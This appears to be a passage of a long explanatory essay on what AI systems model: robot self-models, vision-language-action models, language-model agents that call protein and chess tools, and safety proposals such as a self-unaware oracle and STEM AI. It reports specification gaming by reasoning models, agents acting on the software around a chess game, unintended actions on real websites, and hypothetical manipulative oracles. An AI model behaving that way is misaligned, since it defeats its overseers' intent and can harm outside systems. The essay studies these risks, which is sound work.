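If the forearm hides the upper arm, points inside either should have a high density, but the hidden points should have zero visibility and add nothing to the pixel. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real silhouettes, so the model learns a three-dimensional shape from flat pictures. The researchers had already built in how the base of the arm turns. Their program rotates the coordinates by the first two joint angles before the network receives them.

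To plan a movement, the program adjusts the joint angles until the model predicts that the hand will be at the target. The arm traced a spiral this way and also moved around obstacles, though the researchers had to give the program the obstacles' locations.

For the damage test, Hu and colleagues replaced one link of the arm with a bent one. The silhouettes the model predicted no longer matched the camera's, which showed that something had changed, though moving the camera would presumably have caused a mismatch too. They then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new pictures, and its predictions came to reflect the bend.

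An earlier paper, *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022), describes a robot with 12 joints that learned to predict its own motion from a camera mounted on its body. It could also detect damaged parts and adapt how it moved.

### Why the model includes the arm but not the off switch

The arm's position is a controllable variable, because the model predicts a different position for each set of joint angles the program considers. The robot acts through its body, so a model that is wrong about the body is also wrong about what an action will do. This falls short of self-representation, because the model would describe an identical arm at the same angles equally well.

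The robot also has an onboard computer, but moving a joint doesn't change the computer in any way the silhouettes could show. The researchers compared each picture with the median of all the pictures and removed everything that stayed still, so an off switch in full view of the camera would have disappeared with the rest of the background.

A weak power supply could have affected the data by slowing the motors. If a joint failed to reach its target within a second, the program treated this as a collision and stopped moving the arm in that direction, so a slow motor would probably have registered as a collision.

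### From an instruction to a motor command

A model of the arm is not enough to put a cup in the sink. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction, usually along with the robot's joint positions, and produces motor commands. Developers typically train it to imitate recordings of robots that people operated by remote control. Training maximises

log π(a | o, ℓ),

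the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded movement a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ.

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) built the first VLA, Google DeepMind's RT-2. They started from vision-language models, which had learned from the web to answer questions about pictures, and wrote the robot's actions as text. Each action is a string of eight whole numbers. One marks whether the task is finished, three set how far the hand moves, three set how it rotates, and one sets the gripper.

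Each of the seven movement numbers has 256 possible values. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one action, adjacent values differ by about 0.8 millimetres, and a value of 128 leaves the hand almost where it was. The model generates the numbers as it would generate words, the robot moves, and the model receives a new image. The largest version does this one to three times a second.

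Starting from a web-trained model matters because robot data is scarce. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that Google used 13 robots over 17 months to record people performing kitchen tasks more than 130,000 times. Those recordings include very few of the things a person might mention in an instruction. In one test Lee describes, the researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near framed photos of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data.

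On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as its predecessor, RT-1, which was far smaller and did not start from a vision-language model. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often. Brohan and colleagues also tried instructions that called for knowledge missing from the robot data, such as "move the coke can to the person with glasses". On these, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. A version trained from random weights did very badly even on the tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. However, the web data added no new movements, so RT-2 could only apply the movements in its robot data to new things.

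RT-2 therefore has a working variable for at least some facts about people, because who is in a picture affects where it moves the can. The tests don't show that this variable is controllable. RT-2 only has to output an action, not predict the result. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that an ability to predict could still emerge inside a VLA that has no explicit world model. But in the Taylor Swift test, she appeared only in a framed photo, so the robot had no reason to predict what she would do.

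### Removing the web data from π0.5

π0.5 is a later VLA from Physical Intelligence, a company that former Google roboticists helped to found. It controls two-armed robots on wheels that tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they haven't seen before. It works in two steps, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *π0.5*:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, ℓ).

Given the instruction ℓ, such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a subtask s, such as "pick up the pillow". It then chooses a movement a for that subtask.

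The developers had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots in homes, which supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from sources such as robots fixed in place in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and web data. The web data consisted of captioned pictures, questions about pictures, and pictures with the objects marked. To find out what each source contributed, the developers trained versions of the model without it and asked them to put particular objects away. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.5* (2025), gives the results. A robot "follows" an instruction if it goes for the right object, and succeeds if the object also ends up in the right place.

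| Training data | Familiar objects: followed | Familiar objects: succeeded | Unfamiliar objects: followed | Unfamiliar objects: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No fixed robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

An object is "unfamiliar" here if the robot data contained no objects of its category. Removing the web data made almost no difference for familiar objects but lowered the success rate on unfamiliar ones by 20 percentage points.

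Black and colleagues also tested whole household jobs, such as putting the dishes in the sink, and there the web data made no statistically significant difference. In a separate test, different models chose the subtasks and the full π0.5 carried them out. A version trained without web data chose significantly worse subtasks than the full model. GPT-4 did worst, although it was trained on a vast amount of web text. Broad knowledge was of limited use to the robot until training connected it to what the robot sees and can do.

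This experiment understates how much web data helped π0.5 in one respect. The "no web data" version still began as a vision-language model trained on the web, and the developers left web examples out of only the later training, so the comparison measures the value of continuing to train on web data. RT-2's failure when trained from random weights is better evidence for the value of starting with a model already trained on it.

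### More data of the same kind

Training on several kinds of data does not necessarily widen a model. In the table, recordings from fixed robots in other homes made a much bigger difference than web data, but they showed more arms, kitchens and cutlery. They improved π0.5 within its domain without adding a new kind of thing to represent. Some of the web data also showed more of the same kinds of things, because the developers had added extra pictures of indoor scenes and household objects. Part of the gain on unfamiliar objects may come from training on more pictures of such objects.

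A new sensor may not widen a model either. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a model that uses a robot's joint angles to predict the space its body occupies. According to Hu and colleagues, that model needed five carefully calibrated depth cameras, while their later self-model, which makes the same kind of prediction, needs one ordinary camera. Both models represent only a robot's body.

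New data can widen a model only if it responds to something outside the old domain. Hu and colleagues plan to add sensors for joint torque or motor current. A current sensor could carry information about the power supply, and a model that had to predict its readings might need a variable for the supply's condition. A microphone in a kitchen would pick up people talking. A second camera pointed at the arm would only add another view of the arm.

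Video of people falls somewhere in between. Physical Intelligence reports that first-person recordings of people doing tasks roughly doubled performance where robot data was limited, and that this benefit emerged as the amount of robot data grew. A controller can treat the person in such a recording as another pair of arms demonstrating the task, without representing what the person wants.

Text is different because people write about everything. The models that VLAs start from were almost certainly trained on text about landlords, electricity bills and off switches, none of which a robot has to understand to pick up a pillow. In RT-2's tests, some knowledge about people from this training affected a robot's movements. Neither RT-2's tests nor π0.5's examined knowledge of institutions, which researchers could test by asking a robot to put only the letters from the tax office in a tray.

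A VLA might also recognise an off switch on the robot and have learned what such switches do, but that wouldn't be enough to predict what the switch does to the VLA itself. RT-2 was too large for the robot's computer, so it ran in a data centre and sent commands over the network. One such service could control several robots. Switching off one robot would have stopped its arm but left RT-2 running.

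### How robot training erodes web knowledge

A VLA can lose much of this breadth as it learns to control a robot. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data alone and tested it throughout on questions about pictures. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that robot training overwrites the model's visual knowledge, but the score is too low to show that by itself. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half right. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it now responded to every question with motor commands, though it might still have recognised the objects.

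Probes are better suited to this question because they don't depend on the model's ability to answer. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) uses linear probes to identify the kind of object in a photo from the internal states of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. Ordinary fine-tuning on robot actions substantially lowered the probes' accuracy, so it had removed some of the information or at least made it harder to read. OpenVLA also did markedly worse than the model it started from on a test of general visual knowledge, in every domain except colour.

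Another measure compares how a model's internal states are arranged before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced the similarity for text to 0.34, while a method that ties the states to their original values kept it at 0.91. A new arrangement could hold the same information, so this is weaker evidence than the probes that information was lost. But the second method also made it easiest to read the correct action from the internal states, which suggests that a model can learn to control a robot without losing its understanding of language.

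The usual remedy is to keep training on web data alongside the robot data. RT-2's developers found that this helped with unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts, but their model's general visual ability still fell steeply. *Actions as Language* (2025) calls such mixing the most common effective strategy, but says the right mixture is hard to find because training even one VLA is so expensive. Differences in the mixtures and models may therefore explain the different results.

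*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is an apparent counterexample, but it is about a different kind of forgetting, in which robots lose earlier tasks as they learn new ones. A robot may remember how to open a drawer after learning to fold a towel and still have lost the ability to recognise Taylor Swift.

### Knowledge insulation

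Some of the damage comes from the "action expert", a smaller network that newer VLAs add because writing each movement as a string of tokens, as RT-2 does, is slow. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it into a smooth movement, much as AlphaFold 3 refines random coordinates into a molecule. Its weights are random when training starts, so its early errors are large. In ordinary training, the corrections for those errors pass back into the vision-language model, or backbone, and alter weights that were working well.

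Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) show the effect in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. They told π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Freezing the backbone would protect it completely, but the robot scored 0% when they tried this, because a model trained only on web data doesn't represent what a robot needs for precise movement. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) likewise found that frozen backbones support robot actions poorly, even with a stronger action module.

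Their solution, knowledge insulation, lets the backbone change but controls what changes it. In simplified form, the training loss is

L = L_tokens(θ) + L_movement(φ, sg[h(θ)]).

Here θ stands for the backbone's weights, φ for the action expert's weights, and h(θ) for the internal states that the action expert reads. The operator sg, or "stop-gradient", passes those states on unchanged but blocks corrections from passing back through them, so the second term trains only the action expert. The backbone learns from the first term, which covers web examples and the robot's movements written as tokens. Without those tokens, it would learn nothing about movement. After training, the robot uses only the fast action expert to move.

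In tests, blocking the corrections and adding web data each made robots better at following instructions. Leaving out the web data did the most harm when the corrections were not blocked, which fits the idea that both measures protect the same knowledge. The web data was particularly important for objects the robots had never seen. Driess and colleagues report that insulated models still sometimes ignore instructions, probably because certain scenes and actions nearly always occur together in the training data.

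Other designs keep an undamaged model beside the controller. Yu and colleagues' system contains two copies of the same vision-language model. One stays frozen, and the other is trained to control the robot using the frozen copy's internal states. On four simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 52.5% to 58.4%. The extra size doesn't seem to explain the gain, since a single 7-billion-parameter model reached 44.8%.

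Physical Intelligence's more recent π0.7, from April 2026, combines insulation with a separate image model trained on web data. The image model draws what the scene should look like after the next subtask, and the controller tries to make the scene match. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) found in *π0.7* that the pictures helped with unusual instructions such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". Because the picture changes with the subtask, the image model treats spoons and bowls as things that the robot's actions can affect.

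Protecting the backbone doesn't guarantee that its knowledge will affect the robot's actions. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) proposes testing this by giving the robot a question that it must answer through its choice of action. Researchers then train probes to read the correct answer from each layer of the backbone and the action expert. If the probes succeed in the backbone but fail in the action expert, the model has retained some information about the answer but lost it before choosing a movement.

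## Protein and chess programs as tools of language-model agents

Training a web model to control a robot changes its weights and can damage what it learned from the web. Developers can also combine a broad model with a narrow one without retraining either, by letting the broad model run the narrow one as a program. The broad model is then usually a language-model agent, which is a language model that can call other programs, read their output and choose what to do next.

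Biologists now use language-model agents to design proteins. The agents plan around budgets, deadlines and colleagues. The structure predictors they call have no variables for any of these, and being called by an agent doesn't add any.

### The Virtual Lab

Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford and the research institute CZ Biohub described the Virtual Lab in *Nature* in July 2025. A human researcher gives a scientific problem to a "principal investigator" agent, which creates the specialist agents it needs. For a project on the virus that causes COVID-19, it created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, according to Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025). Every project also has a critic agent.

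A language model runs all the agents, and their instructions give them different roles. In a team meeting, the principal investigator sets the agenda, the specialists respond, the critic looks for mistakes, and the principal investigator sums up. Agents also work on tasks alone in individual meetings. The system can run several versions of an individual meeting in parallel and merge the answers, according to Zou's lecture slides, *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists*. People contributed about 1% of the words in these conversations, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*.

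The task was to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, that would bind to recent variants of the virus. The agents planned the project and chose how to combine three existing programs:

- ESM, a protein language model, estimated which altered nanobodies were plausible proteins.
- AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for several chains at once, predicted the structure of each nanobody together with the virus's spike protein.
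- Rosetta, a package for modelling molecules, estimated how strongly the two would bind.

The agents combined the three results into one score and proposed 92 nanobodies. In laboratory tests, two of them gained the ability to bind recent variants. In *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that binding alone doesn't show that a nanobody would stop the virus or be safe as a drug. They also report that groups of agents without specialist roles had repetitive debates and often failed to agree on a strategy.

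AlphaFold-Multimer took protein sequences and returned predicted structures. The researchers' main standing instruction to the agents was to avoid ideas that would be too expensive to test. That instruction was not part of AlphaFold-Multimer's input, and its predictions would be the same whatever the project's budget.

The agents represented something about the predictor. Zou says they chose nanobodies over full antibodies partly because computer models are more reliable on smaller molecules. If that was the real reason, the agents used information about the predictor's weaknesses in their plan. AlphaFold-Multimer can assign a low confidence score to its own prediction, but it can't respond by proposing a smaller molecule.

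The Virtual Lab team has also looked at training the language model further. In what Zou calls the Virtual Lab School, agents search for papers on topics such as ESM and AlphaFold-Multimer, summarise them, and are fine-tuned on the summaries. One of the test questions in the slides is what ESM is good for. An agent can learn the answer this way without any change to ESM. Stanford reports that the researchers also feed their laboratory results back to the agents. AlphaFold-Multimer would learn from those results only if it were trained on them, and it would then probably learn more about binding but nothing about the laboratory.

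### Budgets, deadlines and licences

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, August 2026) describes a larger project of the same kind at Anthropic. Two of the company's language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed small proteins to bind to 16 target proteins. Claude researched each target, installed and ran open-source design programs and structure predictors, and returned a ranked list of 30 designs per target in each run. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs, but got no usable measurements for one target. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 bound, and 14 of those targets had at least one success.

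Every agent received a prompt of about 16,000 words, about a third of which was scientific guidance. The rest covered how to spend a fixed budget in a fixed time, delegate work to two layers of sub-agents, check results and report them. A run on one target had 24 hours and $10,000 for computing, and a run on 14 targets had 48 hours and $50,000. The developers revised these instructions over a series of test runs until Claude reliably kept working for the whole period and used the full budget. Claude almost certainly had a concept of a budget before the revisions, but that apparently wasn't enough for it to manage one well.

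The system also had to respect licences, including that of AlphaFold 3, which has no representation of its own terms of use. The developers excluded the program's weights on licence grounds but allowed its architecture with another group's weights.

Other companies are building similar agents. *Latent-Y* (2026), a report from the company Latent Labs, describes an agent that takes a short written request, such as one for 88 proteins that bind to a particular human protein, and returns designs ready for the laboratory.

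In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026), Horsman argues that Claude got its results by coordinating specialist models that protein designers already use every day, not by suddenly learning protein physics. Claude's rankings of the designs fit this view. Shanehsazzadeh measured how near the top of each list the successful designs came, on a scale where 1 means that they all came first. Claude's rankings averaged 0.48, compared with 0.35 for a random order and 0.52 for a score computed from the structure predictors alone, so Claude's own judgement added nothing measurable. This doesn't show how well Claude would judge designs without the predictors, though, because Claude was prompted to rank by their scores.

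The combined system also had the predictors' weaknesses. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound to it, but their median score was only slightly below the scores for targets where many designs worked. Structure predictors had similarly left ATP in binding sites that Masters and colleagues had altered so that it should no longer bind. An agent can check a predictor against known cases, as Claude did before relying on the scores, but calling the predictor doesn't correct the predictor's model of chemistry.

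Language models have some knowledge of proteins even without tools. *VibeProteinBench* (2026), which tests language models on protein design, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the basic architecture of a potassium channel and the short sequence that lets potassium through without using tools. The paper concludes that such knowledge shapes what a model does once it has tools. A system that combines a language model with a protein program may therefore contain two models of the same protein, one learned mainly from text and one that works with coordinates, and these can conflict.

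### Whose model counts in a combined system

Claude and its predictors together can reasonably be said to represent a budget, but the predictors don't represent one just because Claude uses them, just as a microscope doesn't come to represent a research grant when a biologist with a grant starts using it.

An experiment could separate the two claims by changing the budget in the prompt from $10,000 to $1,000 and keeping everything else the same. If Claude then ran fewer predictions, the budget would be a variable that the combined system uses. A predictor given the same sequences and random seed would return the same structure under either budget. Shanehsazzadeh's runs with different budgets don't test this, because they also differed in length and number of targets.

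*VibeProteinBench* provides weaker evidence. When agents changed a tool's default settings, they most often reduced the ones that control how much computing it uses. This suggests that the agents predict how a setting will affect the amount of computing a run uses, which would make that amount a controllable variable. But an agent that merely copied low values from example code would behave the same way.

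The plans a system can form depend mostly on the model that chooses its actions. In the Virtual Lab and in Shanehsazzadeh's project, the language model chooses which protein to model, when to stop and which designs to submit, so these choices can depend on anything it represents.

Developers can also reverse the arrangement and put a broad model inside a narrow planner. *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (2024) mentions a chess program in which a language model narrows down the moves and scores positions for a tree search. (AlphaEvolve also uses a language model inside a search, but the search is over programs.) Although the tree contains only chess positions, if the prompt included the opponent's name, the language model's scores could reflect what it had read about that player, and the search would then favour different moves. A narrow planner therefore doesn't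 guarantee a narrow system, and anyone assessing the system has to examine every component whose output can change the choice.

Testing only one component of the Virtual Lab can therefore underestimate the whole system. Tests of AlphaFold-Multimer alone would miss the language model's information about money, and tests of the language model alone would underestimate how accurately the system can predict a protein's shape.

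### Winning at chess with an engine and with a terminal

Suppose someone gives a chess engine and a language-model agent the same goal of winning a chess game. The agent has a terminal where it can type commands to the computer running the game.

| | Chess engine | Language-model agent with a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Represents positions and legal moves exactly | Represents them less reliably, but can run an engine |
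| The opponent | Represents the opponent's possible replies | Can also represent a particular person or program |
| The computer | Has no variable for it in the search | Can represent files, programs and the machine itself |
| The person who set up the game | Has no variable for them | Can represent them and what they probably want |
| What it can do | Choose a legal move | Choose a move, or run any command that its account allows |

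Language models have generally played chess much worse than engines, but an agent that is allowed to install Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish by copying its moves. Doing so changes neither program's weights. Stockfish still computes with positions and moves, and the language model would play no better than before without Stockfish.

The goal also differs. In the engine, a win is a score attached to certain positions. The agent receives the word "win" in an instruction and has to work out what it covers. The word might mean only checkmate on the board, or anything the surrounding software would record as a victory. De Blanc's method of carrying a goal over to a new ontology doesn't settle this, because the agent's world contains many things with no counterpart on a chessboard.

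Some agents in tests of this kind have acted on the surrounding software instead of only playing chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models from all the leading AI companies still engage in specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way that the task's designers did not intend. It also finds that training models to reason by reinforcement learning makes this substantially more common. So although the table shows that an agent could act on the software, whether it will depends partly on how developers trained it.

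### Access and ontology

A system's access is what its outputs can affect and what information its inputs can carry. Its ontology is the set of kinds of things its model distinguishes. The agent has more of both than the engine, so comparing them doesn't show whether access or ontology makes the difference.

A language model that is allowed to print only legal chess moves has an ontology as broad as the agent's, but its access is almost as limited as the engine's, and it can affect other things only through its moves. Giving it a terminal could change its behaviour immediately, without training, because it already represents files and programs and can read the terminal's output as text.

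A chess engine can run on a computer with a terminal and never use it. The engine's search has no variable for computer files, so it can't compare a plan that involves one with a plan that doesn't. Even if a programmer connected the engine's output to the terminal, the terminal would only receive chess moves such as "Nf3" and reject them as unknown commands.

Shanehsazzadeh's project gave Claude access to email, the messaging service Slack and shared documents, and money for computing. Claude had almost certainly learned what an email was from its training text, and the connection let it send one. A structure predictor could not have used the same connection.

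A model with a broad ontology may still be unable to use its tools well. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) describes a language-model agent that works with Rosetta, which has its own complicated scripting language. Prompt instructions weren't enough to make the agent use that language reliably, so the developers had to build an interface that offered meaningful actions and handled the syntax. With it, the agent matched leading specialist models on one standard design task and outperformed human experts on another involving amino acids that don't occur in ordinary proteins.

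Tools can also give a broad model new information without further training. Claude had a library of papers on protein design, and it could use a program published after its own training by reading the documentation. It might form a temporary representation of a kind of thing that was new to it, which would disappear once the text was no longer in its context. A language model can do this because almost anything can be described in text, whereas a chess program may accept only chess positions.

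An agent's mistakes are also more serious when it has access to the real internet, because they can affect other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form. The cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

### MuZero with a network connection

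Giving MuZero a tool would not widen its model if its inputs and actions stayed the same. Suppose MuZero has learned chess, and an engineer connects its computer to the internet. Its representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), still takes only board positions, and its possible actions are still chess moves. If the computer runs at the same speed, every search gives the same result as before, because none of the information about people and electricity on the connected computers enters the calculation.

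Now suppose the engineer adds an action that sends a request to a website and uses up a turn, but doesn't change MuZero's inputs. The policy network needs an extra output for this action, and the dynamics function needs a way to represent it. MuZero never receives the reply, so in training the action only wastes a turn, and MuZero will learn to give it a very low probability. MuZero now has limited access to the outside world, since it can send messages, but its model only has to represent the request as a wasted move.

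The engineer then adds an input, d, for the website's reply, so the representation function becomes h(o₁, …, oₜ, d). Adding the input doesn't help without further training, because MuZero has not learned what the reply means. If the weights attached to d start at zero, the reply has no effect, and if they start at random values, it disturbs a hidden state that was working well.

Training with the new input can change this, depending on what comes back. Suppose the opponent is a person whose fitness watch posts their hours of sleep online. They are tired half the time. A sharp attack wins 90% of games against them when they are tired and 30% when they are rested, while quiet play wins 60% either way. (A win scores 1 and anything else scores 0.) Without the information, both plans are worth 0.60. With it, MuZero can attack when the opponent is tired and play quietly when they aren't, which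 is worth

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75.

If the lost turn subtracts 0.05, asking first is worth 0.70, which is still better than not asking. If the website returned the weather in another city, asking would be worth only 0.55, and training would favour ignoring both the website and the weather.

In the first case, training favours a variable for how tired the opponent is. This variable would affect MuZero's moves, so its model would have widened to include a fact about a person. The variable would not be controllable, because the request reveals how much the opponent slept but doesn't change how tired they are. As with recharging the battery, MuZero would have to try the request often enough in training to learn that it is worthwhile. Because MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, it couldn't search separately through the cases of a tired and a rested opponent before the reply arrived,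 but its value network could still learn that making the request has an average value of 0.70.

Even then, MuZero wouldn't need a variable for the watch, the website or the company that runs it. But if the website sometimes went down and MuZero's input included a warning beforehand, training would also favour a variable for outages, because a request during an outage wastes a turn.

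## Proposals to keep an AI ignorant of people or of itself

MuZero's model widened when an engineer gave it new information and a reason to use it. Some safety researchers want to apply this in reverse, by deciding in advance what a powerful AI must never represent and then keeping the information, or any reason to use it, out of its training.

### Three proposals

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes leaving the AI itself out of its world model. The AI would be an oracle, meaning that it only answers questions. It would learn by predicting missing pieces of internet data, much as language models do, so its world model could include people, companies and computers, but would have no special entry for the AI, its parts or the consequences of its outputs. If the oracle ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI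 project was using that machine, but it would not conclude that the project was "me".

To find a cure for cancer, the operators would have a program search the oracle's model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The answer might describe a university scientist who combines an immune therapy with a blood therapy, and people would then try that combination. Byrnes argued that an oracle unaware that it was giving answers could not choose them to manipulate its readers or to keep itself running.

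In the same year, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked researchers to put more work into designs that do without a model of people. Many safety proposals require such a model because they have an AI learn what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted alternatives partly because an AI that has learned little about people is further from being able to manipulate them. They also thought that tests of such an AI would be more informative. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and the plans look good to the people who check them. This is fairly good evidence that the plans are good if the AI has no model of what people approve of, but an AI with such a model may have found plans that look better than they are.

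Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI", from 2020, is a more specific design of this kind. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal states, to check that it wasn't representing anything outside those subjects.

| Proposal | What the model must leave out | What it may include |
|---|---|---|
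| Self-unaware oracle | Anything marked as itself or as its own output | People, companies, computers and other AI systems |
| Avoiding human models | What people want, think and do | Whatever else the task requires |
| STEM AI | Everything outside science, engineering and mathematics | Molecules, materials, theorems |

If Byrnes's oracle came to represent itself, the failure would be more serious than the same failure in a STEM AI, because the oracle would already know a great deal about people. The STEM AI would still have to learn how to persuade anyone.

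### The argument they share

All three proposals depend on the same three premises:

1. A system can't plan around something that its model doesn't represent.
2. Training can keep that thing out of the model, and it will stay out while people use the system.
3. The restricted system is useful enough that people will use it instead of a broader one.

If all three conditions hold, people could use a very capable AI without worrying that it was planning against them. An ordinary chess engine meets the first two, since its search has no variable for its off switch, but it is useful only for chess. The proposals are meant to provide the same protection with a system that can cure diseases.

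### Harm without a plan

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that a process can gather resources without being aware of anything. Evolution, for example, has no model of the world, yet it has filled the Earth with organisms that compete for food and territory. The commenter also gave financial markets as an example.

Byrnes replied by distinguishing three ways a system might end up doing something that preserves it. It may do so purely by chance. It may do so by chance and then repeat the action because it worked, as a population of bacteria does. Or it may choose the action because it foresees the result, as people do. He argued that a self-unaware oracle could not do the third, and that the first two are much easier to control.

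The commenter answered with an imaginary program whose only aim is to fill memory with zeros. It knows nothing beyond the memory it can read and write. By luck it finds a security flaw and overwrites other programs' memory. Then it finds that certain network messages bring back more zeros, and it floods the internet with those messages. Eventually it produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The commenter admitted that the story depends on a lot of luck, but thought that people underestimate how lucky a powerful search can be.

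Trial and error needs much less luck if each step is rewarded separately. Suppose a harmful course of action has five steps, and a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the next step. If every step produces more zeros, trial and error needs about 5,000 tries. If only the complete sequence produces more, it needs about 1,000⁵, or a million billion. A planner with a good model could find the same sequence without trying it. So the first premise seems right about planning, and losing the ability to plan removes a large class of dangers, but not all of them. The evolved radio circuits are a small-scale example of what remains, since they exploited nearby PCs without representing them.

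An oracle's answer can also be harmful without any intention behind it. Byrnes's examples are a scenario in which "cancer is cured" because a plague has killed everyone, and a description of a drug that omits that it starts a plague. He would ask follow-up questions about the treatment's effects on lifespan and the environment, but these would help only if somebody thought to ask the right one.

### The oracle that reads about itself

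If the oracle finds a cure for cancer and its operators let it keep reading the news, the news will be full of stories about the famous oracle in Mexico. As Byrnes points out, it will have to model this oracle to predict the news, and it may even read its own source code. When the operators ask for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it may predict that scientists in Mexico will ask their oracle for one, and it then has to predict that oracle's answer.

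It can't do this perfectly, because a complete simulation of itself would have to contain another simulation of itself, and so on. It would use an approximate model, which might be wrong. If it expected the famous oracle to give manipulative answers, it would predict such answers and therefore give them, even though it had no wish to manipulate anyone. Byrnes considered this extremely unlikely, since such a belief would be a very specific mistake with no obvious cause. But the internet contains many stories about AI systems that deceive their makers, so a predictor trained on it could easily make this mistake.

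As a precaution, he suggested asking for a cure invented by a group with no access to any AI oracle. This should work while most research happens without AI. As AI does more of the research, the world described in the question becomes less like the real one, and the evidence behind the answers becomes less relevant.

A system can model the famous oracle without representing that oracle as itself. Byrnes holds that no amount of third-person information can produce a first-person perspective, which fits Lewis's example of the two gods. A chatbot could still work out what it is, as the amnesiac Lingens did, by matching the questions it receives to published descriptions of itself. Byrnes's design avoids this route because separate code searches the world model, and the model never receives a question.

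Another commenter doubted that anyone knows how to build such a system. A system that knows it affects the world can often predict the world better, so training may produce a self-model whether or not the designers want one. Byrnes had suggested labelling some variables as knowledge of the world and others as knowledge of the system, and preventing the two from mixing. Programmers can do this with variables they write themselves, but training creates a neural network's internal variables without labels, so somebody would first have to find out which ones concern the system.

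Byrnes accepted part of the criticism. He withdrew two of his examples of self-unaware systems and described the post as brainstorming. He had also warned that the idea doesn't apply to agents, because an AI that acts and observes the results would immediately start to model itself.

### How much can a system infer from very little?

A STEM AI's training data would contain no news stories about a famous oracle. The danger is that a sufficiently intelligent system might infer what the outside world is like from the limited data it has.

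Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described such an inference in the story *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars across the galaxy brighten or dim, timed so that one change reaches the Earth each second. The Earth in the story has far more people of Einstein's ability than ours does. After years of work, they conclude that the first 4,194,304 signals form a grid, which may be a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid, ten years later, shows that some of the objects move. A third shows how they accelerate, and physicists correct their theories.

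The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens who are simulating our universe on a computer. Humanity learns how they think, persuades them to provide internet access, and has tiny machines built in their world before the aliens suspect anything. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a very small part of the information in what he observed. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, at least as one hypothesis among others.

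Yudkowsky also states two limits. The first is that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even so, 20 bits could in principle single out one possibility among about a million. The second is that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. An apple falls the same way whoever drops it, so a video of the apple alone provides almost no information about that person's character.

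The story is consistent with this limit. People work out the aliens' physics from the grids, but they learn about the aliens' psychology only after the pictures show the aliens waving their tentacles and trying to teach the word for "rock". They get the details of alien technology from the aliens' internet. If a training set had no correlation with people, even a vast intelligence could only imagine them as one of the many kinds of being that might exist.

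Such a training set would be hard to make. Protein databases reflect which species biologists chose to sequence. In a collection of mathematics problems, the use of base ten is evidence of creatures with ten fingers, and the choice of exercises shows what students find difficult. A commenter on Byrnes's post once worked for an advertising company that removed personal details from its data to the legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

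### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

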